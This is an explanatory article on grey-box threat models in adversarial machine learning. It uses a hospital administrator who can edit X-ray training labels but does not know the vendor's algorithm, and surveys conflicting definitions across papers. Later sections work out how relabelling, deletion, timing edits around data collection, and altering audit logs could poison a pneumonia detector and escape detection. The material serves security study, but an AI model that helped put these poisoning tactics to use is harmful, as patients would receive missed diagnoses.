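# Grey-box threat models for insiders who can reach the data but do not know the learning algorithm

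## What can an attacker know about a machine learning system?

A machine learning system learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, fraud detectors and programs that read medical scans all work this way. Anyone who can tamper with the examples can therefore influence the rule, and anyone who understands the rule can look for inputs that it gets wrong. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, since a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing against another.

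A data insider is an attacker who has legitimate access to the training examples but has never seen the code that learns from them.

### A hospital and its vendor

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. For years, its radiologists have stored each scan in a database with their diagnosis. The hospital sends copies of these records to an outside vendor, which builds a model from them. After that, the hospital sends the vendor each new scan and gets back a prediction. An administrator at the hospital maintains the database but never sees the vendor's code.

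*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, assigns a letter to each of four things an attacker could know about this arrangement. The training data, D, are the scans with their labels. The features, X, are the properties of each scan that the model uses. For example, the vendor's software might measure the brightness of each region of the lung and pass only those numbers to the model. Neural networks trained on images can need almost no such step, because the features are the pixels, and Biggio and Roli point out that any attacker knows this. The administrator may therefore be missing a lot of information about the features or almost none, depending on a choice the vendor made without telling her.

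The learning algorithm, f, is the method that turns examples into a rule. It includes the type of model, such as a linear classifier or a neural network of a certain design, and the quantity that training is meant to minimize. The parameters, w, are the numbers that training produces. They are stored on the vendor's servers, and together with f they make up the finished model.

Training itself is a minimisation. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set it out in a form that, with the letters above, comes to this: choose the w that minimises

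Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is the i-th scan, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty for getting that scan wrong. A common penalty is the squared error. Let the label 1 stand for pneumonia, and let the model, at some point in training, give a diseased scan a score of 0.2. The penalty is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and raising the score would shrink it. Had the administrator changed that label to 0, the penalty would be (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and *lowering* the score would shrink it. Her edit pulls w in the opposite direction, although she has never seen w and has no idea what kind of model f is.

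One altered scan among many thousands will usually make little difference. Knowing the rest of the system would help an insider work out how many scans she needs to alter, and which ones.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

Biggio and Roli divide a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The field describes goals with three terms borrowed from computer security. An integrity attack causes errors that suit the attacker while the system otherwise runs normally, as when the hospital's model misses pneumonia in one group of patients. An availability attack makes the system useless, for instance by raising so many false alarms that the radiologists switch it off. A privacy attack extracts information that the system should keep confidential. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still sorts attacks into these three categories. Goals also differ in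 breadth, since an attacker may care about a single patient's scan or accept any error.

An attacker's knowledge is described by which of D, X, f and w they know, and how exactly they know each one. An attacker who knows all four is white-box, and one with no inside knowledge beyond the task and perhaps the model's outputs is black-box. The administrator falls in the grey-box range between them. Capability covers what the attacker can alter and within what limits. For example, a forged scan must still look like a chest X-ray to any radiologist who opens it.

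In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data so that the model trained on it behaves as they want. They can add new records (injection) or edit or delete existing ones (modification). The poisoning rate is the share of records that the attacker has added or changed. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a set of a million, a rate of 0.025%.

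A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to an already trained model so that the model misjudges it, without interfering with training. In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to recover facts about the training data or the model, such as whether a particular patient's scan was used in training.

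These families demand different kinds of access. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use. An administrator who had planted a trigger in the hospital's old scans would still need the mark to turn up on a new one. (Somebody who controls the training code can plant a backdoor too, but that person would be at the vendor.)

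In November 2025, a working group of the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations, named model poisoning and data corruption among the threats to AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026).

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Much of this vocabulary comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues considered intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network and label each event normal or hostile. They sorted attacks on such learners along three axes. The account of goals above covers two of them, the type of security violation and how narrowly the attacker aims. The third, influence, separates *causative* attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from *exploratory*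 attacks, which leave training unchanged and probe the learner, or analyse it offline, to find out something useful. Biggio and Roli note that the two are now more commonly called poisoning and evasion, though "exploratory" also covers attempts to extract private information.

The 2006 paper analyses one causative attack in full, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains on the points it accepts. To get a hostile point accepted, the attacker keeps placing new points on the edge of the sphere, on the side facing that target, and each retraining moves the centre a little closer to the target. Barreno and colleagues showed that if the detector starts with N honest points, moving the centre by r radii takes at least N(eʳ − 1) attack points. With 1,000 honest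 points, a shift of one radius takes at least about 1,700 attack points, and a shift of two radii about 6,400. The attacker can locate the edge exactly because they know the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state. An attacker without that knowledge cannot follow this method exactly.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy to the list of violations and modelled the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm. The attacker then picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data at the time of use, "potentially with knowledge of" the algorithm. An exploratory attacker has only the second procedure. The word "potentially" leaves room for the data insider, who can corrupt the training data without knowing which algorithm the defender picked.

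Huang and colleagues also described two ways to limit what the attacker can change. In their insertion model, the attacker has full control over a small number of records, which may be new or may replace old ones. In their alteration model, the attacker can change any record, but only by a limited amount. A spammer fits the insertion model because he can write any message but send only a limited number. Someone adding traffic to a network fits the alteration model because every measurement also includes other users' traffic. A database administrator could conceivably fit either model, depending on her permissions and on who checks the tables.

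### Knowing a thing and being able to change it

Vassilev and colleagues treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as separate dimensions, which are easy to confuse because "access" covers both in ordinary speech. They list control of training data, the model, test data and source code as capabilities, along with the ability to send queries and any limit on changing labels. They add that access to the data, the code or the parameters may be crucial to a stronger attack even for someone who cannot modify any of them.

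The hospital administrator's position, assuming that she has permission to write to the tables as well as read them, looks like this:

| Component | Does she know it? | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (D) | Yes | Yes |
| Features (X) | In part: she has the scans, but may not know what the vendor measures | Only their values, by altering scans |
| Learning algorithm (f) | No | No |
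| Parameters (w) | No | Indirectly, when the vendor trains on data she has altered |

The bottom row is unusual because the insider can affect the parameters without knowing them, and this makes poisoning possible for her. Other people around the same system have different combinations of knowledge and influence. A researcher with a read-only copy of the scans knows D but can't change anything. A patient who submits a doctored photograph through a telemedicine service may alter one record of a dataset he has never seen.

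Experiments by the Berkeley group show that an attacker's knowledge can vary separately from its power. In one, Huang and colleagues attacked a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a backbone network. The attacker added junk traffic while the detector was training, so that a later flood aimed at the same target would look normal. They compared three attackers, all of whom could add traffic but not remove it. The first knew nothing about existing traffic and added junk at random. The second could see the volume on the link where the junk went in. The third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, which nobody could know in practice; the researchers included this case to find the method's limits. When the second attacker's junk raised average traffic by 10%, the share of floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

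Huang and colleagues also studied SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the filter trains on them as spam, and it then starts to filter out legitimate mail containing those words. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send an entire dictionary. One who knows which words the victim's mail tends to contain can do at least as well with a shorter list, and one who can guess part of an expected email can target that message. Here too, the attacker's knowledge improves while their power stays fixed. That power is fairly modest, because the spammer cannot label messages and must rely on the victim to mark them as spam. An administrator with write access to a table of labels could change them directly. Huang and colleagues modelled outsiders, who can usually create only malicious examples,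 and left insiders who alter benign ones to future work.

Healthcare staff also seem to distinguish access to the data from access to the model. In *SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 106 American practitioners how feasible various kinds of access would be for various attackers. For healthcare practitioners as attackers, the ratings averaged 4.78 for reaching or altering training data and 3.25 for direct access to the model's parameters or architecture. For cloud providers of machine learning, the two averages were nearly equal, at 4.92 and 4.69. These ratings are impressions, not measurements of anyone's permissions, and only about one respondent was a healthcare IT administrator.

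Abtahi and colleagues describe insiders similar to the hospital administrator. These insiders, who include radiology technicians and clinical data analysts, can add training samples during their normal work but have no access to the model's code or the training systems. Unlike the administrator, they know in general terms what type of model is in use. The attack scenarios built on this threat model are hypothetical.

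The early literature mostly assumed the opposite, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm but may lack the data. Barreno and colleagues treated the algorithm as common knowledge, as "a standard security practice". An attacker who probes a system without knowing what type of boundary it draws might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few. Huang and colleagues appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They were readier to suppose that the attacker lacked the data, because organisations often protect user data separately, though they allowed that an insider might have it. The hospital administrator has the data but does not know the algorithm, so an experiment in which the attacker knows f and has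 to guess at D does not measure how much damage she could do.

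## What makes an attack grey-box, and why do definitions differ?

Most researchers would call the hospital administrator a grey-box attacker. They would also use the term for her opposite, someone who knows exactly how the vendor's software learns but has never seen the hospital's scans. Distinguishing the two requires a more exact description than "grey-box".

### A notation for partial knowledge

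Biggio and Roli write an attacker's knowledge as a list of the four components, θ = (D, X, f, w). A plain letter means the attacker knows the component exactly. A hat means the attacker has only an approximation, so D̂ is a substitute dataset and f̂ is a guess at the learner. The parameters w can include hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training.

They name four cases. The hospital examples here are only illustrations:

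| Case | Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (PK), white-box | (D, X, f, w) | An engineer at the vendor who can open every file |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (LK-SD), grey-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | A former engineer who remembers the design and downloads public X-rays |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate learners (LK-SL), grey-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | A rival who knows what the software measures, but not how it learns |
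| Zero knowledge (ZK), black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | A stranger who knows that the product detects pneumonia |

The attacker usually has only an estimate of w because it has only estimates of other components. In the LK-SD case, the attacker collects scans from a similar source, perhaps gets the real model to label them, and trains f on the result. This produces a surrogate model, whose parameters ŵ estimate the real ones. An attacker who knew D, X and f exactly could get very close to w in the same way, and would lack only the random choices made during training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on defending image classifiers, formally defines an attacker much like this as black-box, with knowledge of the model's architecture and training procedure but not the randomness or the parameters.

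*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the attacker assumes the wrong learner, the estimated parameters ŵ may not be the same kind of object as the real parameters w. Suppose the vendor's software measures the brightness of 100 regions of each scan. A linear classifier then has 101 parameters, one weight per region and a constant, while a neural network with a single layer of 50 hidden units has 5,101. An attacker who guesses a linear classifier when the vendor uses a network has not estimated the vendor's parameters at all. The surrogate is useful only if it reacts to a bad record roughly as the real model would.

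Biggio and Roli also put a hat on f when the attacker knows the learning algorithm but uses a simpler model to plan the attack, because the calculations against the real one are too hard. They classify this attacker as LK-SL too.

Attackers rarely have perfect knowledge, but assuming they do gives testers an upper limit on the damage to expect. "Zero knowledge" is also an exaggeration, because anyone attacking a product knows what task it performs and therefore roughly what data it was trained on. For example, a model that distinguishes between animals must have been trained on pictures of animals.

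### Placing the data insider

Assume for now that the vendor trains directly on pixels, so that the administrator knows the features. Her knowledge is then

(D, X, f̂, ŵ)

with the real data and a guessed learner. She can copy the table, train a model of some plausible type on it, and use that as her surrogate.

None of the four named cases matches the data insider, who knows the data D but not the learning algorithm f. LK-SL comes closest, but its attacker also has only limited knowledge of D. LK-SD is the reverse of the insider's case, since its attacker knows f but has only limited knowledge of D. The data insider therefore knows more than an LK-SL attacker and less than a PK one.

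Muñoz-González and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, had earlier defined LK-SL without this gap, as (D, X, M̂, ŵ), where M is their letter for the learner. Their attacker has the *real* training data, for instance because the model's owner trained it on a public dataset, and lacks only the algorithm, which is exactly the data insider's position. The later review kept the label but replaced D with D̂, without explanation. A paper that reports "LK-SL attacks" could be using either definition, so a reader has to check the formula.

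Having only substitute data can make a practical difference. Substitute scans may come from other machines and other patients, so an attacker who plans with them can be wrong about the data as well as the learning algorithm. The administrator has the real data, so she can be wrong only about the algorithm. She also knows how many records there are, which an outsider has to estimate. This number matters in the sphere attack that Barreno and colleagues analysed, where the number of attack points grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

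The notation omits some things that an insider may or may not know. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning also co-written by Biggio and Roli, use a different list: the training data, the model and everything about how it was built, and the test data. They added the test data because some attacks depend on it, which earlier papers had not said. An attack designed to make a model misjudge one particular input will not generally work on another input of the same class. If the administrator wanted the software to miss pneumonia in one particular patient, she might need the scan that the hospital had yet to take, even if she knew every old scan in the database.

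### Raw records and training data

So far D has meant both the records in the hospital's database and the examples that the model learns from. In a working system, these can be quite different. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the stages between stored data and a trained model, using the platforms at Uber and Google as its reference. Software extracts records from the store and checks them for anomalies. It then cleans and transforms them, computes features, and splits the result into sets for training, validation and testing. Labels may come from a separate process, and a further step may discard some features before training.

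Bitton and colleagues separate access to raw data from access to training data, and divide knowledge the same way. An attacker with raw-data knowledge knows the exact records but not the transformations that follow, while one with training-data knowledge knows both.

A database administrator normally works at the raw end. Unless the vendor uses the pixels unchanged, her position is closer to

(raw D, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

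where "raw D" means that she can read every record but cannot see what becomes of it. Even this may flatter her, since she may not know which scans the vendor rejected or set aside for testing.

The difference matters as soon as she edits a scan. Suppose the vendor shrinks each scan by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. If she brightens one pixel by 160 levels, the average of its block rises by only 160/16 = 10 levels, which may barely affect the model's output. If the vendor instead crops the scan to the lungs, a change to a pixel in the corner is lost. Biggio and Roli make the same point about malware. Some detectors classify a program by its behavior when it runs, so adding code that never runs will not change the result. An attacker who wants to change a model's output needs at least a rough idea of which features the model uses.

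Attackers can sometimes anticipate the processing. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on Polygraph, a tool that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. The attackers added noise to the worms' traffic. When Polygraph broke this traffic into pieces, it built its signatures from ones that did not identify the worm. Designing such noise presumably takes some knowledge of how the tool breaks traffic up.

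Labels are less exposed to this problem. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists, among realistic settings for its attack, an employee at a data provider who can reach the label fields but not the feature pipelines. If the administrator changes a diagnosis from "pneumonia" to "healthy", it still says "healthy" after the vendor has shrunk the scan. (A vendor that pays its own radiologists to relabel everything would undo the edit.)

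The distinction matters more in some fields than in others. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker's knowledge of the features is an important assumption wherever feature extraction comes before training, as in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare.

### What counts as the secret

If an attacker either knows or does not know each of four components, there are sixteen combinations. "Grey-box" can cover fourteen of them, all except knowing everything and knowing nothing. A few of these hardly make sense, such as knowing the parameters but not the type of model they belong to. Vassilev and colleagues define grey-box as a range. Their examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They do not list an attacker who knows all the data but not the algorithm, but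 they also cite the FAIL model, a framework for classifying grey-box attacks.

Other researchers have used "grey-box" for one part of the range, and the part they choose seems to depend on what their branch of the field treats as secret.

In privacy research, the secret is often the training data. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, survey attacks that try to determine whether a model was trained on a given record. Their grey-box attacker can query the model and holds part of the training data. They classify full access to the data as white-box, and note that an attacker who had it would have no membership left to infer. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) examines attempts to infer general facts about the data used to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular job). Its grey-box attacker knows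 the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and has similar data from elsewhere, which corresponds roughly to (D̂, X, f, ŵ).

*Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) also studies privacy, but it uses "black-box" and "grey-box" only to describe access to the model. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a grey-box attacker has something more, such as knowledge of the architecture or of the public model that the owner started from. The paper treats knowledge of the data separately, as auxiliary information. Under these definitions, an administrator who cannot query the vendor's model has less access than a black-box attacker, however many scans she can read.

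Research on evasion often defines a grey-box attacker as one who does not know about the defence. In *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a way to detect manipulated inputs, the grey-box attacker knows the model but is unaware that a defence is in place. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) use the same meaning in a survey of poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. Their grey-box attacker can know everything except the defence, including the features, architecture, parameters and training data. Usage varies even within evasion research. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), the grey-box attacker knows the defence as well.

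In malware detection, the hardest thing for an attacker to learn is often which properties of a program the detector measures. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, say that grey-box knowledge usually consists of these features. They rate access to the training set separately, as none, read, add or modify. Unless they state otherwise, a grey-box attacker in their tables knows the features but has no access to the training set, which is almost the reverse of a database administrator's position. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) studies detectors that keep learning from newly collected programs. Its attacker also uses the same features as the defender but cannot see the private training set, and works with public data and a proxy model. In the notation, this is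 (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), the LK-SL case from Biggio and Roli's review.

Papers on poisoning tend to grade attackers by how well they know the model. In *PACOL* (2023), which attacks systems that learn a series of tasks, the grey-box attacker knows the architecture and the black-box attacker does not. Neither has the exact training data for the targeted task. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), a paper on backdoors, requires less knowledge. Its grey-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data, and can guess the general family of model. In the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), the attacker may know either the architecture or a subset of the training data, but not the complete set. Read literally, that excludes an administrator who can reach all the data. Chang and colleagues, writing about healthcare, count an attacker as grey-box if they know the model family, the task, the type of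 data or the preprocessing.

Some definitions depend on what the attacker can do. *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers test defences against backdoors, gives the example of a grey-box attacker who can inject records into part of the training data but cannot control the model or its training. It also applies the term to defenders, such as one who has the model's weights but not its training data. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classes attacks that query the target as grey-box and attacks that rely on a surrogate as black-box, and states that this departs from earlier taxonomies.

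The table lists the main definitions and, for each, the label that would apply to a data insider who knows the features but not the learning algorithm.

| Source | What "grey-box" means | The data insider |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016 | No such category; for attacks on a finished model, partial or full training data counts as white-box | White-box |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | Limited knowledge, typically of the features and the type of learner | Grey-box, but not a named case |
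| Bitton and colleagues, 2021 | Used for some privacy attacks; evasion with a surrogate trained on the real data is black-box | Black-box |
| Ramirez and colleagues, 2021 | Everything except the defence | Knows too little |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2021 | Usually the features | Grey-box, with "modify" access listed separately |
| Cinà and colleagues, 2022 | No such category; attacks through a surrogate are "black-box transfer" | Black-box |
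| Salem and colleagues, 2022 | More than queries, less than full access to the model | Off the scale, unless she can query |
| *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, 2024 | Partial knowledge, or the ability to query | Grey-box |
| NIST, 2025 | Anything between white-box and black-box | Grey-box, but not among the examples |
| Wu and Cao, 2025 | Queries and a portion of the training data | Has too much data |
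| *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025 | The architecture or a subset of the training data | Has too much data |
| *The Last Line of Defense*, 2025 | For example, can inject data but cannot control training | Grey-box |
| *The Eminence in Shadow*, 2025 | The task, the kind of data and a rough idea of the model | Grey-box, if she can guess the model family |
| *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, 2026 | The features, but not the training set | Not covered |

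Individual papers are not always consistent either. Papernot and colleagues define black-box attacks as assuming no knowledge of the model and count training data as white-box information, but their summary of published attacks includes black-box attackers who have the training data. In their entry on black-box attacks, Ramirez and colleagues say that access to the clean training data is enough to give an attacker the advantage.

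*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the data insider almost exactly, as an adversary who knows the training dataset but not the learning algorithm. It lists this adversary under capability and assumes they can modify data and labels, while an adversary who knows neither the data nor the algorithm can only inject new records. In practice, knowing the data and being able to modify it need not go together.

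### When two papers use one word

Readers often compare results by label without checking the definitions. When papers use the same label for different threat models, readers can mistake a difference between two attackers for a difference between two defences.

Two papers on regression, the prediction of a number instead of a category, use different labels for similar attackers. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the parameters. The attacker also lacks the training set and collects a substitute. The paper calls this black-box. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has substitute data and knows the algorithm but not the parameters. Both attackers fit Biggio and Roli's LK-SD category. A security team that wanted to know what a complete outsider could do might search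 for "black-box poisoning", find the 2018 results, and overestimate the outsider, because the attacker in those experiments already knew the learning algorithm.

A hospital could make the opposite mistake when choosing a defence. If a supplier reports good results against "grey-box attackers" in the sense used in *DAFAR*, the tests covered attackers who knew the model but not the defence, and who altered inputs after training. Those results are not evidence that the defence works against an administrator who edits the training labels.

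Researchers have been pointing out for years that papers describe attackers' access inconsistently. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of work on evasion, observes on a page headed "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks" that many studies described as black-box allow differing amounts of grey-box access. Wu and Cao found the same confusion in research on membership inference. Salem and colleagues note that small differences in how papers state an attacker's abilities make the results hard to relate to one another.

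The formulas show which results carry over from one attacker to another. If two attackers can change the same things, and one knows at least as much as the other about every component, any attack open to the less informed attacker is also open to the better informed one. The data insider, (D, X, f̂, ŵ), can therefore do whatever an LK-SL attacker with (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) can do, if necessary by ignoring some of what she knows. An attack that succeeds for the LK-SL attacker is also available to her, but a defence that withstands LK-SL attacks may still fail against her. A defence that holds against an attacker with perfect knowledge should also hold against her, provided that the testers found the strongest attack.

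No such inference is possible between the data insider and an LK-SD attacker, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), because each knows something that the other has to guess. The same is true of an administrator who sees only raw records and the attacker in the 2026 malware paper. The administrator has the real data but has to guess the features, while the attacker knows the features but has to find other data.

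## What can an insider with administrator access do that an outsider cannot?

A patient who uploads a photograph to a telemedicine service adds one record to a database but can't see, correct or remove the others. The hospital administrator may be able to do all three. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* says that poisoning is easy when an application takes its training data from untrusted sources, which describes the patient's upload better than the hospital's own archive. The vendor has reason to trust the archive, but that means also trusting everyone who has permission to change it.

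Suppose the archive holds 100,000 scans, including 400 that show pneumonia and come from a portable X-ray machine, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. An attacker wants the vendor's model to miss pneumonia on portable scans.

### Reading every record

An outside contributor sees only his own submissions and whatever the hospital publishes. He does not know that there are 400 such scans, so he must guess how many contrary examples would outweigh them. The administrator can count the scans with a single query. She can also look for small groups of patients, where a few changes affect a large share of the examples.

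She also learns from the archive what an ordinary record looks like, which scanners the hospital uses, how its radiologists word their findings and how often they disagree. She can find scans so ambiguous that a wrong diagnosis would pass for an honest mistake. An outsider who forges a record without this knowledge may give it a scanner model that the hospital has never owned.

An administrator can do some harm without machine learning. For example, an outsider needs membership inference, which is difficult, to establish whether a model was trained on a particular patient's record, but an administrator can look the patient up in the data.

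An insider with administrator access may see more of the data than the people whose job is to catch her. According to Abtahi and colleagues, most healthcare institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies across identifiable records for fear of breaking privacy law. American and European rules allow such analysis for some purposes, including security, but a hospital must first set up formal procedures and document its reasons.

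### Editing, deleting and relabelling

The difference between adding a record and changing one is easy to work out in a simplified case where the model can recognise this kind of portable scan but cannot tell one from another. If training minimises squared error, the model's best prediction for the whole group is the average of the group's labels. All 400 scans have the label 1, for pneumonia, so the model predicts 1.

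The outsider can only add scans of the same kind with the label 0. After he adds m of them, the average is 400/(400 + m). The administrator can change existing labels from 1 to 0, and after k changes the average is (400 − k)/400.

| Target for the average label | Scans the outsider must add | Labels the administrator must change |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.5 | 401 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 3,600 | 360 |

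In general, lowering the average of n such records to a takes n(1 − a)/a additions but only n(1 − a) edits. Each edit does more because it removes a correct example and creates a false one. A real model also learns from the other 99,600 scans, so the exact ratio would not hold, but an attacker should still need fewer edits than additions.

The administrator's edits are also harder to notice. The outsider must supply 3,600 plausible scans, which add 3,600 rows to the archive. The administrator changes existing records, so the number of rows stays the same and every altered record still has a genuine scan, a real patient and a real date. A check of the images would find nothing wrong. To detect the edits, somebody would have to read the scans again or compare the labels with the radiologists' original reports.

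An outsider cannot delete scans. If the administrator deleted all 400, the model would have to detect pneumonia on portable scans from what it had learned on other machines. It might do this badly or quite well, so deletion is less reliable than relabelling. But deletion leaves no false record to find, only a gap that a backup might reveal.

Professional annotators have part of this power. If three annotators label each scan and the majority decides, one dishonest annotator can change the result only where the other two disagree. An administrator can edit the final label regardless of how the three voted.

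### Acting across retraining runs

Vendors often retrain a model as new records arrive. An administrator can revise or withdraw records that have already been submitted, while an outsider can usually only keep adding new ones, for as long as he likes. The administrator can also work slowly. At five records a week, she would change 250 in 50 weeks.

How long an edit lasts depends on how the vendor retrains. If every run uses the full archive, a label she changed once affects all later models. If each run uses only the last two years of scans, her edits eventually drop out and she has to make new ones. She never knew the learning algorithm, and replacing it doesn't remove her edits in either case, because the new algorithm learns from the same records.

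She might also change records shortly before the vendor collects its copy and restore them afterwards. Anyone who later inspected the hospital's table would find nothing wrong, but the vendor's copy would still contain the edits if the vendor had kept it.

How much she gains by repeating the attack depends partly on whether she can see the results. The sphere attack that Barreno and colleagues analysed required knowing where each retraining had moved the detector's centre. If the hospital stores the vendor's predictions in a database that she maintains, she can check whether the model has started to label portable scans as healthy. Otherwise she is repeating the attack without knowing whether it works.

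### Validation data and logs

Before releasing a model, a vendor tests it on records kept out of training. Suppose the administrator relabels all 400 scans as healthy, and the vendor then picks 20% of the archive at random as the test set. About 80 of the mislabelled scans will be in it. A model that classifies them all as healthy will get a perfect score on this group, although it would score zero with the correct labels.

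The outsider's attack, by contrast, would leave some evidence in the test set. If he added 3,600 false scans, about 720 of them would go into the test set, but so would about 80 genuine ones with correct labels. A model that called the whole group healthy would be wrong on those 80, or 10% of the group. That is a fairly small signal, and an evaluator would have to look at portable scans separately to see it.

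The administrator loses this advantage if the vendor tests on another hospital's scans or pays its own radiologists to label the test set. An administrator who can edit the archive therefore may not be able to reach the test data.

Databases can log who changed which row and when. An outsider who submits records cannot alter this log, but an administrator may be able to edit it or switch it off, depending on where the hospital keeps it and who else controls it.

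### Who has which access

The table gives typical permissions for several roles. Actual permissions vary a great deal between organisations, so the table is only a starting point for an inventory.

| Role | Can usually read | Can usually write | Knows the learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Own submissions, public data | New records | No |
| Clinical technician | Records of patients they handle | New scans, perhaps corrections to their own | No, or only the general type |
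| Annotator | Records in their queue | Labels for those records | Usually not |
| Contractor | Anything from one extract to a full copy | Anything from nothing to the whole table | Depends on the job |
| Database administrator | The whole archive, perhaps the logs | Any record or label, including deletions | No |
| Machine learning engineer | Processed training data, code and model | Code and processed data, perhaps not the archive | Yes |

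These roles can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. A machine learning engineer at the vendor knows far more than the administrator and is not a data insider. But if the engineer can alter only the vendor's processed copy, the vendor erases those changes whenever it takes a fresh copy from the hospital, while the administrator's changes are included in each new copy.

A technician who takes X-rays has less access to old records than the administrator but may be better placed to use a backdoor, because the technician both contributes to the archive and produces the new scans, where the trigger has to appear. The administrator can add the trigger to new scans only if they pass through a system she controls on their way to the vendor.

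Contractors are the hardest to classify. A firm that moves the archive to a new server might hold a complete copy for a month and have permission to change all of it, while a firm that supplies annotators might see a few hundred scans a day. The hospital can withdraw access when the contract ends, but the contractor will still know what it learned about the data.

An outsider who steals an administrator's credentials can read and change the same records as the administrator for as long as the login works. He is not strictly a data insider, because his access isn't legitimate. He may not know some things the administrator does, such as which departments would notice an odd diagnosis, but his actions will be logged under the administrator's name. Even a hospital that trusts all its administrators therefore has to consider what their accounts can do.

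### Eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare AI

Abtahi and colleagues give the most detailed account of insiders in a single field, drawing on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. They used results from laboratory experiments to consider how similar attacks might unfold in a hospital, but did not attack any working system.

The paper's insider has less power over the system than a database administrator. Besides radiology technicians and data analysts, the paper lists pathology staff, research coordinators and people who maintain electronic health records. They can add samples, but they cannot alter the software that runs the finished model. They have no "privileged system controls" and can manipulate data only within their authorised access. Their possible motives include harming a particular group of patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a competitor and personal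 gain.

The eight scenarios cover a wider range of attackers than this description suggests. In the table, "confidence" is the paper's own rating of how well existing research supports each scenario.

| Target | What the attacker does | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | An insider adds 250–300 scans to an archive of a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
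| Language model that advises on medication | An insider adds 100–200 biased examples to a set of 1,000–5,000 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider enters fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that several hospitals train jointly | One compromised hospital sends poisoned model updates | More than a year | Medium |
| Clinical AI that learns from automatically written notes | 200–500 fake patients recite scripted histories | More than a year, or never | Low |
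| Organ allocation | An insider alters 500–1,000 of more than 100,000 past records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | An insider alters 300–500 records from past crises | More than a year | Low |
| General medical model sold to 50–200 institutions | Someone who has compromised the vendor's training adds 1,000–2,000 samples | More than a year | Medium |

The paper describes the scenarios as "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and none has a rating of high confidence.

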